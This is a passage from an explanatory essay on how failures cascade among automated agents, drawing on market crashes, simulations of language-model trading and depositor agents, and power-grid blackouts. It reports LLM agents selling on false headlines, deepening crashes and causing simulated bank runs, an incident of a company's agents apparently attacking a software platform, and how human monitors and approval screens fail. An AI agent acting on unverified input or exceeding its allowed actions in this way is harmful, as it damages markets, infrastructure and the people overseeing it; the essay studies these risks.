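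Nagaraj and Lee also describe how agents react to each other's behaviour, using a number λ for how strongly each agent follows the average of the rest. Following the others multiplies the harm from a shared shock by 1 / (1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. If λ rises in a crisis, the agents move together even when each runs on a different model, but that rise is a conjecture. The herding experiments they cite suggest that language models follow the crowd less than human professionals do unless instructed to maximise profit, but no experiment has yet tested whether the models follow it more under stress.

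Percolation gives the size of a cascade but not its timing. For that, Nagaraj and Lee use a *self-exciting process* (or Hawkes process), in which every harmful event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Agent k has harmful events at the rate

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σ Γₖⱼ h(t − s),

where the sum runs over every earlier event, s is the time of that event and j the agent where it happened. (This λ is a rate, unlike the one above.) The term μₖ is the rate at which agent k goes wrong with no help from the others. Γₖⱼ is the average number of events at k that one event at j directly causes, and the curve h spreads that effect over time.

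The process stays stable only if the *spectral radius* of the table of Γ values is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the expected number of events is multiplied each round in the long run. Suppose one fault in the bakery's agent causes four in the mill's on average, while one fault in the mill's causes 0.2 in the bakery's. A round trip takes two rounds and multiplies the expected number of faults by 0.8, so the factor per round is √0.8, or about 0.89. The cascade dies out even though faults quadruple on the way from the bakery to the mill.

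When all agents are alike and each event directly causes η others on average, the long-run rate of events is μ / (1 − η), where μ is the basic rate. The long-run rate is twice the basic rate at η = 0.5 and ten times at η = 0.9, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1. A rising number of small incidents might therefore be a sign that an ecosystem is nearing the threshold at η = 1.

The curve h does not affect the threshold, so two ecosystems with the same Γ values can both have runaway cascades, even if one takes seconds and the other weeks. People need to step in when the threshold is crossed, but whether they can depends largely on the generation time.

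Nagaraj and Lee also derive a version of the response-window condition for one agent drifting towards a limit. Detection time plus reaction time must be shorter than the *escape time*, which is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. In their example, a trading agent's borrowing will reach its limit in 20 seconds. An automatic monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and needs about 35 checks, or 3.5 seconds, to detect the drift with confidence. The automatic brake takes another 0.05 seconds. If the monitor checked every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

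By their formula, the monitor would have to look more often than about every 0.57 seconds, even though the drift lasts 20 seconds, because no single look is conclusive. A person who needed 20 seconds to apply the brake would be too late no matter how often the monitor looked.

Some actions leave no time to step in, such as a payment that nobody can recall. In the model, the chance of at least one such event over a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where Λ is the rate at which the events occur. Monitoring does not change this chance, because the model assumes that review cannot intercept the action. If the owner's system holds every large payment until somebody has examined it, that assumption fails and people regain some time to intervene.

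Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration, and they say the central open problem is estimating these numbers from real deployments. Their thresholds show which quantities are worth measuring, but not whether today's agents are above or below them.

### How quickly can people respond?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of people supervising automatic systems, deals mainly with industrial process plants. Its central irony is that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including rare emergencies, while the operator loses the practice needed to handle them.

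Noticing a fault is already difficult. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, reports that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People therefore need automatic alarms to notice rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

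Understanding what is happening takes even longer. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and acts on minimal information. The operators' habit developed in calm conditions, so it only roughly indicates how long a takeover might last. In real emergencies, the time has ranged from three minutes for NORAD's staff to more than two hours for the crew at Three Mile Island.

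Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For faster failures, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the process.

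For response times like these, the cascade formula gives a minimum generation time g. If the harm becomes permanent when a round reaches 10,000 new agents, people who need time H to respond can prevent it only if g is greater than H × ln R / ln 10,000. The table shows this minimum for three response times.

| Time people need | R = 1.1 | R = 1.5 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.6 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 7 seconds |
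| 30 minutes | 19 seconds | 79 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 8 hours | 5 minutes | 21 minutes | 57 minutes |

If language-model agents take two minutes to act on a mistake and R is 1.5, there would thus be enough time for a half-hour response, although the fault would have reached about 1,300 agents by then. If R is 3, a half-hour response would be too slow. The owners could not leave the agents unattended overnight at either value of R.

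Most of the evidence about people who supervise AI agents concerns how well they pay attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews earlier research, applies Bainbridge's argument to agents. Agents produce steps and messages faster than people can meaningfully review them, and users who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

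An approval screen may therefore add less time than it seems to. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly notes that a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement. It adds that researchers know less about how oversight quality changes while somebody works with an agent and nothing signals a need for extra care. Users have no such signal at the start of a cascade.

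Requiring human oversight does not remove these limits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

### Three ways to lose the window

Most obviously, a cascade can be too fast for anyone to step in. In the 45-second example, a person who needed five minutes to understand an alarm would be too late even if it went off in the first second. People also lost control this way in the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Closer monitoring cannot fix this, as Bainbridge explains. Designers often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more factors into account, so people cannot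 check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Other cascades are slow but go unnoticed. With R = 1.5 and one round per hour, a fault that began at 6 p.m. and went unnoticed until 9 a.m. would have reached about 1,300 agents. Someone who checked after the first hour would have found only two or three affected. In the 2003 North American blackout, a failed alarm system left control-room operators unaware of the growing trouble for more than an hour.

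Automatic controls can also hide a fault. Bainbridge warned that they may keep correcting for a failure, so that readings look normal, until it has grown beyond control. Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest recording what an agent attempts as well as what results. In their model, a fault can also be invisible because no monitor covers it. For example, if every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations and none records their target, the agent could switch from deleting code in a scratch copy to deleting it in the main version without changing any reading. More monitors of the same kind would not help. Five monitors that read the same log are also hardly better than one, since a corrupted log would make all of them wrong.

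There seems to be no systematic record of how long AI incidents take to detect. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a closed-door discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, describes detection as mostly reactive, with incidents coming to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Detection by these routes probably takes days or longer. The summary reports points that gathered notable support, not a consensus, and it covers many kinds of harm besides cascades. In one case that also suggests slow detection, OpenAI found only on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably attacked the software platform Hugging Face a week earlier.

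People may also see the cascade in time but lack the authority or means to stop it. The bakery's owner, for example, cannot stop the mill's agent from buying grain. If the owner needs three hours to find somebody at the mill who can, those hours count towards the time to decide and act.

The Future Society describes a similar division between companies after an incident. The developer of a model knows how it behaves and the company using it sees the effects, but confidentiality clauses typically prevent them from seeing each other's data. Nobody can then tell whether the fault began in the model, in later adjustments to it or in its connections to other systems. The same barriers would presumably slow a diagnosis while a cascade was still spreading. The Future Society adds that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal authority to act on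 it.

Even people with full authority may have no safe way to stop a system. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which the crew has to stabilise because they cannot turn it off. A company that has handed its payments to agents may face a milder version of this problem. Switching the agents off would stop wages as well as mistaken payments, and the staff who once made payments by hand may have left or forgotten how.

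## What have automated markets shown?

For decades, programs in financial markets have interacted without waiting for people. Richard Bookstaber, who had managed risk at Wall Street banks, applied Perrow's theory to these markets in his 2007 book *A Demon of Our Own Design*. He argued that new financial products make markets more complex, while borrowing couples them tightly, because a fund that has borrowed against its holdings has to sell as soon as their value falls too far. One of his examples is the crash of October 1987. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures by formula as share prices fell. They sold faster than bargain hunters could decide to buy, so prices kept falling, which triggered more sales. Like Perrow, Bookstaber doubted that adding safeguards would help much, and he preferred simpler products and less borrowing.

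### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The order was worth about $4.1 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Summary of the SEC-CFTC report* (2010). The company wanted to protect shares it already owned, and its program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). It had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

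The official account comes from the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms hold only small positions, and at about 2:41 they began to sell too. The E-Mini price fell about 3 per cent in the next four minutes. Few others wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

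This trading raised the volume, and because the selling program set its pace by volume, it sold faster. Volume is normally a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, but here it rose while buy orders were running out, much as the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island rose while the reactor was losing coolant. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders for E-Minis were worth about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

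At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange CME, called Stop Logic, halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. The rule is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. After the pause, selling pressure eased, buying interest grew, and the price began to recover. The company's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

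Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what is happening. But traders can still enter orders during a Stop Logic pause, even though none can execute, and this gave buyers a chance to catch up with sellers. The timing suggests the pause stopped the fall, though the price might have turned anyway.

Trading in individual shares was also severely disrupted from about 2:45 p.m. Many trading firms' programs had stopped automatically because prices had moved so sharply, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart them. Few real offers were left, so some orders were matched with placeholder quotes, which firms posted at absurd prices only because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a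 few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. The Dow Jones index, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told the regulators that its markets had functioned properly. About 5.7 million of the main E-Mini contracts changed hands that day, so the 75,000-contract order was only 1.3 per cent of the volume. This comparison understates the order's effect, because most of that volume came from traders who bought and sold again within moments. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. The program executing the order sold about 35,000 of those 80,000, more than the 30,000 difference between long-term selling and buying.

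Economists have explained the crash in different ways. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six types and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that, for hours before the crash, one-sided trading had been driving out the firms that normally stand ready to buy. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the order records in 2017 and found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

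These explanations are partly compatible. A large order would have done less damage if more buyers had been present, and the high-frequency traders' rapid exchanges mattered partly because the selling program counted them.

### Knight Capital and the false tweet

Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms at the time, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. A technician installing new software had missed one of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders. The new software reused a setting, called a flag, that had once switched on a feature Knight stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30, the flag activated the old code on the missed server. That code no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. Within about 45 minutes it had turned 212 customer orders into trades of some 397 million shares.

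Knight's staff had time to act but made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The flag then activated the old code on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set them up as alarms or acted on them.

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9 per cent within three minutes and recovered within a few more, after the agency and the White House denied the story. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the temporary loss at $136 billion and blame automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline. But people could also read the tweet and sell within three minutes, so programs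 probably did not do all of the selling.

Of the three events, the Flash Crash comes closest to a system accident in Perrow's sense. The selling program, the high-frequency traders' programs, the automatic pauses and the placeholder quotes all worked as their owners had set them up, and the harm came from how they combined. But it doesn't fit Perrow's later, narrower definition, in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, because one company sold $4.1 billion of futures without a price limit.

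Knight's loss was only partly a system accident. The interaction between a reused flag and forgotten code is the kind of hidden connection Perrow described, and the staff's misguided repair resembles the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island. However, one firm owned every part of the system, ordinary checks would have caught the missed server, and although the orders moved the prices of many shares, other firms' systems did not fail in turn. The fall after the tweet was a common-mode failure in a tightly coupled market, not a system accident, because one false input reached many traders at once and they reacted predictably.

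People also had very different amounts of time to respond to the three events. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but misunderstood the fault, while the denial of the tweet came within minutes and worked. In the Flash Crash, the price fell for about 13 minutes, but the worst of the fall took less than five.

### Price spikes too short for people

In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for very fast crashes and spikes in US share prices. They counted a crash whenever a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when the same happened upwards. They found 18,520 of these events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that the king is in check.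 Events shorter than roughly a second were more common than the pattern of slower events would suggest. Johnson and colleagues explained this with a model in which many programs choose from a small number of strategies, so they crowd into the same ones.

The price records did not show who had traded, so they could not confirm this explanation. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined many of the same kind of events in 2012 and traced most of them to a type of order that sweeps through one exchange's offers even if other exchanges have better prices. If they are right, a typical event was one large order hitting a thin market, and a cascade among programs is not needed to explain it. Most of the events also did no harm beyond the trades themselves. The events show that prices can move too fast for a person to respond, but not that failures spread from program to program at that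 speed.

### Language-model traders and false news

AI agents that use language models are slower than these programs, but they can read the news. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, such agents kept the price closer to the asset's true value on average, until all of them read the same false comments. The true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90 over 100 rounds of trading. Every order the agents placed moved the price in the right direction when they read ordinary commentary, but with the false comments only 68 per cent of orders did so for a Gemini model, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Even without false comments, prices became more volatile as the agents' share of the market grew.

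Ross and colleagues' simulated market included a dealer that always offered to buy and sell, with a 0.5 per cent gap between the two prices. Because this dealer could not withdraw as buyers did in 2010, the simulation cannot show whether agents would set off that kind of crash.

Wang and Saxena first gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) descriptions of a market and a holding of 300 shares, and asked each for one order. After an unsourced headline claimed that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always the whole holding. The researchers also replayed the 2013 Associated Press hoax tweet with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of cases and Gemini in 96 per cent, while Luna almost always held and usually asked for confirmation. With the original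 name, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases, because it often recognised the hoax. It had apparently learned about that event without becoming more careful with unverified news in general, so testing agents on famous incidents can be misleading.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a single share worth $100. Groups of agents acted on the decisions measured in the first experiment, and each agent took four minutes to decide, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading design, takes. The false headline alone lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 agents, it did so in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300, in every run.

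The settings of the simulation explain why speed mattered more than the amount sold. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price is below $100. If others sell S shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy just as fast, which happens at a fall of about

S / 80 dollars.

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50 at that rate, and the simulated price fell by 2.6 per cent. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each hold the same total, but they sell nearly all of it within four minutes. That is close to 500 shares a second, for which the formula gives a fall of about $6. In the simulation, the average lowest point was 9.6 per cent below the true value, probably because each agent sells its whole holding at once and the simulated market becomes thinner when prices move sharply.

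In one run that Wang and Saxena describe, each agent needed four minutes to decide, so the price stayed at $100 until the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. Somebody watching only the price would have seen nothing wrong during that delay. Only a person who had seen the headline, or could see what the agents were about to do, had time to step in.

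The number of agents needed to crash a simulated market depends on the assumptions. When agents decided at different speeds, from one to ten minutes, they spread out their sales, and 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs, though 600 did so in 97 per cent. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents in September 2026, so 1,500 would be about 1 per cent of them. But all 1,500 would have to hold the same company's shares and react alike on the same day, which is a demanding condition.

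### Agents that sell because prices fall

Agents can also make a crash worse without any false news. Wang and Saxena simulated a 9.2 per cent fall started by an outside seller. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3 per cent, because the model often sells once a holding is losing money. The fall reached 35.9 per cent when the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four. Agents using Luna, a model that does not trade on price changes alone, had no effect.

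Wang and Saxena found that an ordinary safeguard proved dangerous, much as Perrow would have expected. They gave each agent a stop-loss that sold its holding after a 3 per cent loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits (the reproduction number was above 1). The agents did not deepen the fall when the limit only stopped them from trading. An automatic freeze on new orders after a sharp fall also kept them from deepening it, provided that the freeze worked without consulting the language model.

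Published designs for trading with language models mostly lack controls that operate outside the model. Wang and Saxena audited 15 academic schemes and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven schemes had released their code, and none of them enforced a stop-loss or a limit on holdings independently of the model. But none of the released programs could place a real order. A company that connected one to a brokerage account might add its own limits, and US and EU rules already require brokers or algorithmic traders to have some controls of this kind. The audit shows what builders would inherit from the research, but it doesn't show how commercial agents work.

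Similar self-protective behaviour can ruin a simulated bank. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 agents act as depositors for 12 rounds. In each round, every agent stated how likely it was to withdraw, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether it did. The bank could pay everyone if they waited, but early withdrawals forced it to sell assets at a discount. In a second setting, eight lenders chose whether to renew their loans to a borrower. Fu and colleagues ran each setting five times with each of seven models and did not instruct any agent to cause trouble. The bank failed in 77 per cent of runs and the borrower in 83 per cent.

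No model was reliably safe. DeepSeek's depositors saved the bank in all five runs, but its lenders ruined the borrower in all five. With Claude Sonnet, the bank failed every time, but the borrower survived in three of five runs.

Fu and colleagues also let agents make binding promises not to withdraw. When depositors could organise such a promise among themselves, the bank survived 74 per cent of trials, up from 23 per cent. Paying depositors to stay worked less well, because the payments added to the bank's debts. Timing mattered in every version. Without promises, the borrower failed in 29 trials, 26 of them before its first assets had matured. Trials in which agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the money by the third round succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent where they had committed 10 per cent or less. Agents that are willing to commit early may also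 be less inclined to panic, so the comparison does not prove that early promises caused the success.

The failure rates do not estimate how often agents would cause real bank runs, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which failure was possible but avoidable, and every agent in a run used the same model. We can also learn little from them about human response time, because the rounds have no fixed length. Still, the depositor agents were coupled in a way that an owner checking only for direct links between them would miss. In the basic version, they exchanged no messages and saw only the bank's overall position one round late, yet each withdrawal left less for the others.

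### Shared views and synchronised selling

These simulations raise the question of whether the danger comes from agents thinking alike or from agents acting at the same moment. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tried to separate the two in a model of AI advisers that manage people's savings. The model covers 20 large US companies and uses their share prices from 1990 to 2022. The simulated advisers follow fixed rules and use no language model, but Kohli set how similar their opinions are to match measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues.

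He estimated an average correlation of about 0.49 between the advisers' views, given how many people use each company's model. By the earlier formula for independent forecasters, millions of clients count as only about two independent investors (1 / 0.49). Dividing the clients evenly among any number of companies would raise this to no more than 3.5, because models from different companies also tend to agree.

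In Kohli's model, automatic risk control moved the overall market index. Half of the advisers cut their clients' holdings when prices became volatile, and three in ten cut them after a large loss, so many sold at once. The advisers' uniform views did not cause market-wide crashes. An adviser that prefers one share to another sells the second to buy the first, so shared views crowd clients into the same companies but have little effect on the index.

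Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trading pushed down the index over five days. When the advisers managed 5 per cent of the market, the fall exceeded 1.4 per cent in only the worst 1 per cent of cases. This threshold was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as under older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month. Spreading clients across ten companies' models barely changed it. Varying the risk rules from client to client cut it by about half, and combining this with slower selling and a cap on total trading cut it by 63 per cent.

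The shares studied fell 40 per cent in the 2020 crash. In replays of past crises, advisers managing 10 per cent of the market would have deepened that fall by almost 9 percentage points. They would not have deepened the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

Kohli's conclusion seems to conflict with the experiments of Ross and colleagues and of Wang and Saxena, in which shared beliefs caused market-wide errors. Much of the difference arises because the markets in those experiments have a single asset, so agents who share a bad opinion can only sell it, whereas Kohli's advisers can switch to other shares. When Kohli gave all the advisers the same false bad news, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent. When the false news reached only the users of one company's model, the market fell by 1.05 per cent if that company had four-fifths of the clients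 and by 0.19 per cent if it had a tenth. Variety among models therefore protects against a fault in one of them, but not against false news that reaches them all. In Kohli's market model, it also does not stop risk rules from triggering sales at the same time.

### Simulated and real markets

The four simulations show that certain mechanisms can work, and the more robust ones appear in more than one design. Their numbers are much harder to apply to real markets, because each simulation leaves out something that was important in 2010. Ross and colleagues' dealer never withdraws, and Wang and Saxena's value traders always know the true value and keep buying. Kohli's model moves in whole days, so it could not produce a 20-minute crash. He also notes that real professional traders might either dampen the selling or profit by trading ahead of it. None of the four includes a person who can step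 in. Real people might stop the agents or panic along with them, so the simulations could either overstate or understate the risk.

Comparing a simulation with data on what agents do in real markets would be a better test, but such data hardly exist. Kohli says AI advisers do not yet trade on a scale that would allow an estimate. Regulators' surveys mostly describe cautious use. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in late 2024 that only 2 per cent of AI uses at financial firms involved fully autonomous decisions. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, listed trading among the uses of AI, but found that firms were applying the newest models mainly to internal work such as automating tasks and communications. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, reported in December 2025 that its members used generative AI most often to summarise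 documents and extract information, and it warned about agents that act without a person's approval.

By 2026, concern about AI trading agents had grown faster than the evidence. The Bank of England warned in the middle of the year that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and in June Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about herding by AI trading agents, as Wang and Saxena report. Robinhood's 150,000 accounts show that ordinary investors had begun to hand trading to agents, but we can't tell from the number of accounts how much they trade, which models they use or how often their owners approve an order. A regulator would need that information to judge whether a real market was near the thresholds in the simulations.

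## Why do power grids fail in seconds and supply chains over weeks?

Slack delays a fault on its way from one part of a system to the next. In a supply chain, the slack is often a stock of goods. If a bakery uses half a tonne of flour a day and keeps ten tonnes, it can go on baking after its mill stops delivering for

stock / daily use = 10 / 0.5 = 20 days.

When deliveries stop, a bakery can keep running until its stock runs out. In the cascade model, this delay is part of the generation time. Halving the stock halves the delay, and a bakery with no stock stops immediately.

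Power grids hold hardly any stock of electricity. Generators must at every moment produce as much as customers use, and the energy in their spinning parts would cover full output for only a few seconds. If production falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal level, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand falls, the frequency rises. Voltage also has to stay within limits. Operators control it partly through *reactive power*, the part of the electrical flow that delivers no energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers it.

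Automatic devices called relays disconnect lines and generators when readings pass a set limit. This protects the equipment but immediately shifts the load to the remaining lines and generators. Perrow classed grids as tightly coupled systems with mainly linear interactions. Recent failures give some reason to doubt that the interactions are mainly linear.

### The North American blackout of 2003

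On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. Their power shifted to other lines, which became overloaded. The operators received no alarms and did not realise how weak the system had become.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by about 3:46 p.m. only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant, might still have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. At 4:06 p.m. another important line switched off, and lines and generators then failed one after another until about 4:13 p.m. The blackout affected 50 million people in eight US states and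 Ontario, according to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The operators therefore had about an hour and a half to respond, but they did not act because they did not know that anything was wrong. The final collapse lasted about seven minutes, too short for anyone to find out which lines had failed and agree on what to do. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004), the task force blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power. These failures are mostly familiar, and trimming trees and checking that the alarms worked could have prevented them. The blackout was a system accident more in how it spread than in how it began.

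### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within half a minute. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the first significant voltage swings to about 10:30 that morning. Power flows later began to oscillate, and the operators damped the oscillations with a procedure that the French and Spanish operators had agreed in advance. The procedure also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

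While the voltage was low, the operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand, and they did not have time.

The voltage climbed from 12:32. Large solar and wind plants had cut their output by about 500 MW, according to POWER, a trade magazine. These plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less of it just when the grid needed them to absorb more. The margin for error was also small. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines in normal operation, while generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts.

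| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada switches off, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz switch off (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces switch off (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last ordinary (alternating-current) lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

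When a generator switched off, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed other generators past their limits. The second loss came 19 seconds after the first, but the third came only one second later. The simple cascade model assumes a constant generation time, but here the time between losses shrank as more generators approached their limits. Klaus Kaschnitz, who helped lead the panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. That was 21 seconds after the first transformer switched off.

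Automatic defence plans then cut off customers. This helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel concluded that the plans could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Portugal had its power back after about 12 hours and Spain after almost 16.

The panel found no single cause, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, weak voltage control and rapid cuts in output among the interacting factors. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that neither too much renewable energy nor a lack of spinning mass caused the collapse. The blackout comes close to Perrow's system accident, since several of the steps that made it worse were ordinary or even sensible. But it does not meet his narrower definition, because many generators had protection settings that broke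 the rules or did not suit the grid, and some conventional power stations did not control voltage as required.

People could have prevented the blackout by hand only during the two hours after 10:30. But after the operators damped the oscillations, the voltage was higher, though still within the permitted range, so they had little reason to hurry.

### Data centres that react in the same way

Customers can also disturb a grid by disconnecting at the same time. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a component failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic controls tried several times to put the line back into service, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. During these dips, data centres using about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power. The *Incident Review* published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC),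 which sets standards for the continent's grids, found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of this load.

Data centres switch to batteries during a dip, and many return to the grid moments later. But some also had a control that moved the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid. It stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect these sites by hand. Retrying a failed line and leaving a grid that keeps dipping are both sensible rules, but nobody had checked how they would work together.

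This was mainly a common-mode failure, because the data centres reacted to the same dips rather than to one another. The grid's frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment.

A similar event at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026 did include a small cascade. PJM, which runs the grid serving Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that a line fault first caused 2,970 MW of data centres to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Each megawatt lost in the first wave therefore led to the loss of about 0.37 in the second, well below the threshold of 1. The figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to more than the total loss of about 3,800 MW that PJM measured. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, while the standards allow 30.

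Many sites react at the same moment because companies reused the same designs from campus to campus, according to Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services who was giving his own views in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. As a result, thousands of nearly identical devices now disconnect at similar readings. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, because switching to batteries costs a data centre nothing, while losing its computers could be very expensive. The batteries give the data centre slack, but switching to them passes the disturbance on to everyone else on the grid.

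The Virginia events have grown larger. PJM counts losses of about 1,500 MW in July 2024, a similar amount in February 2025 and about 3,800 MW in July 2026. NERC's chief engineer, however, put the February loss at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. In another review, NERC (2026) found that cryptocurrency mines behave similarly.

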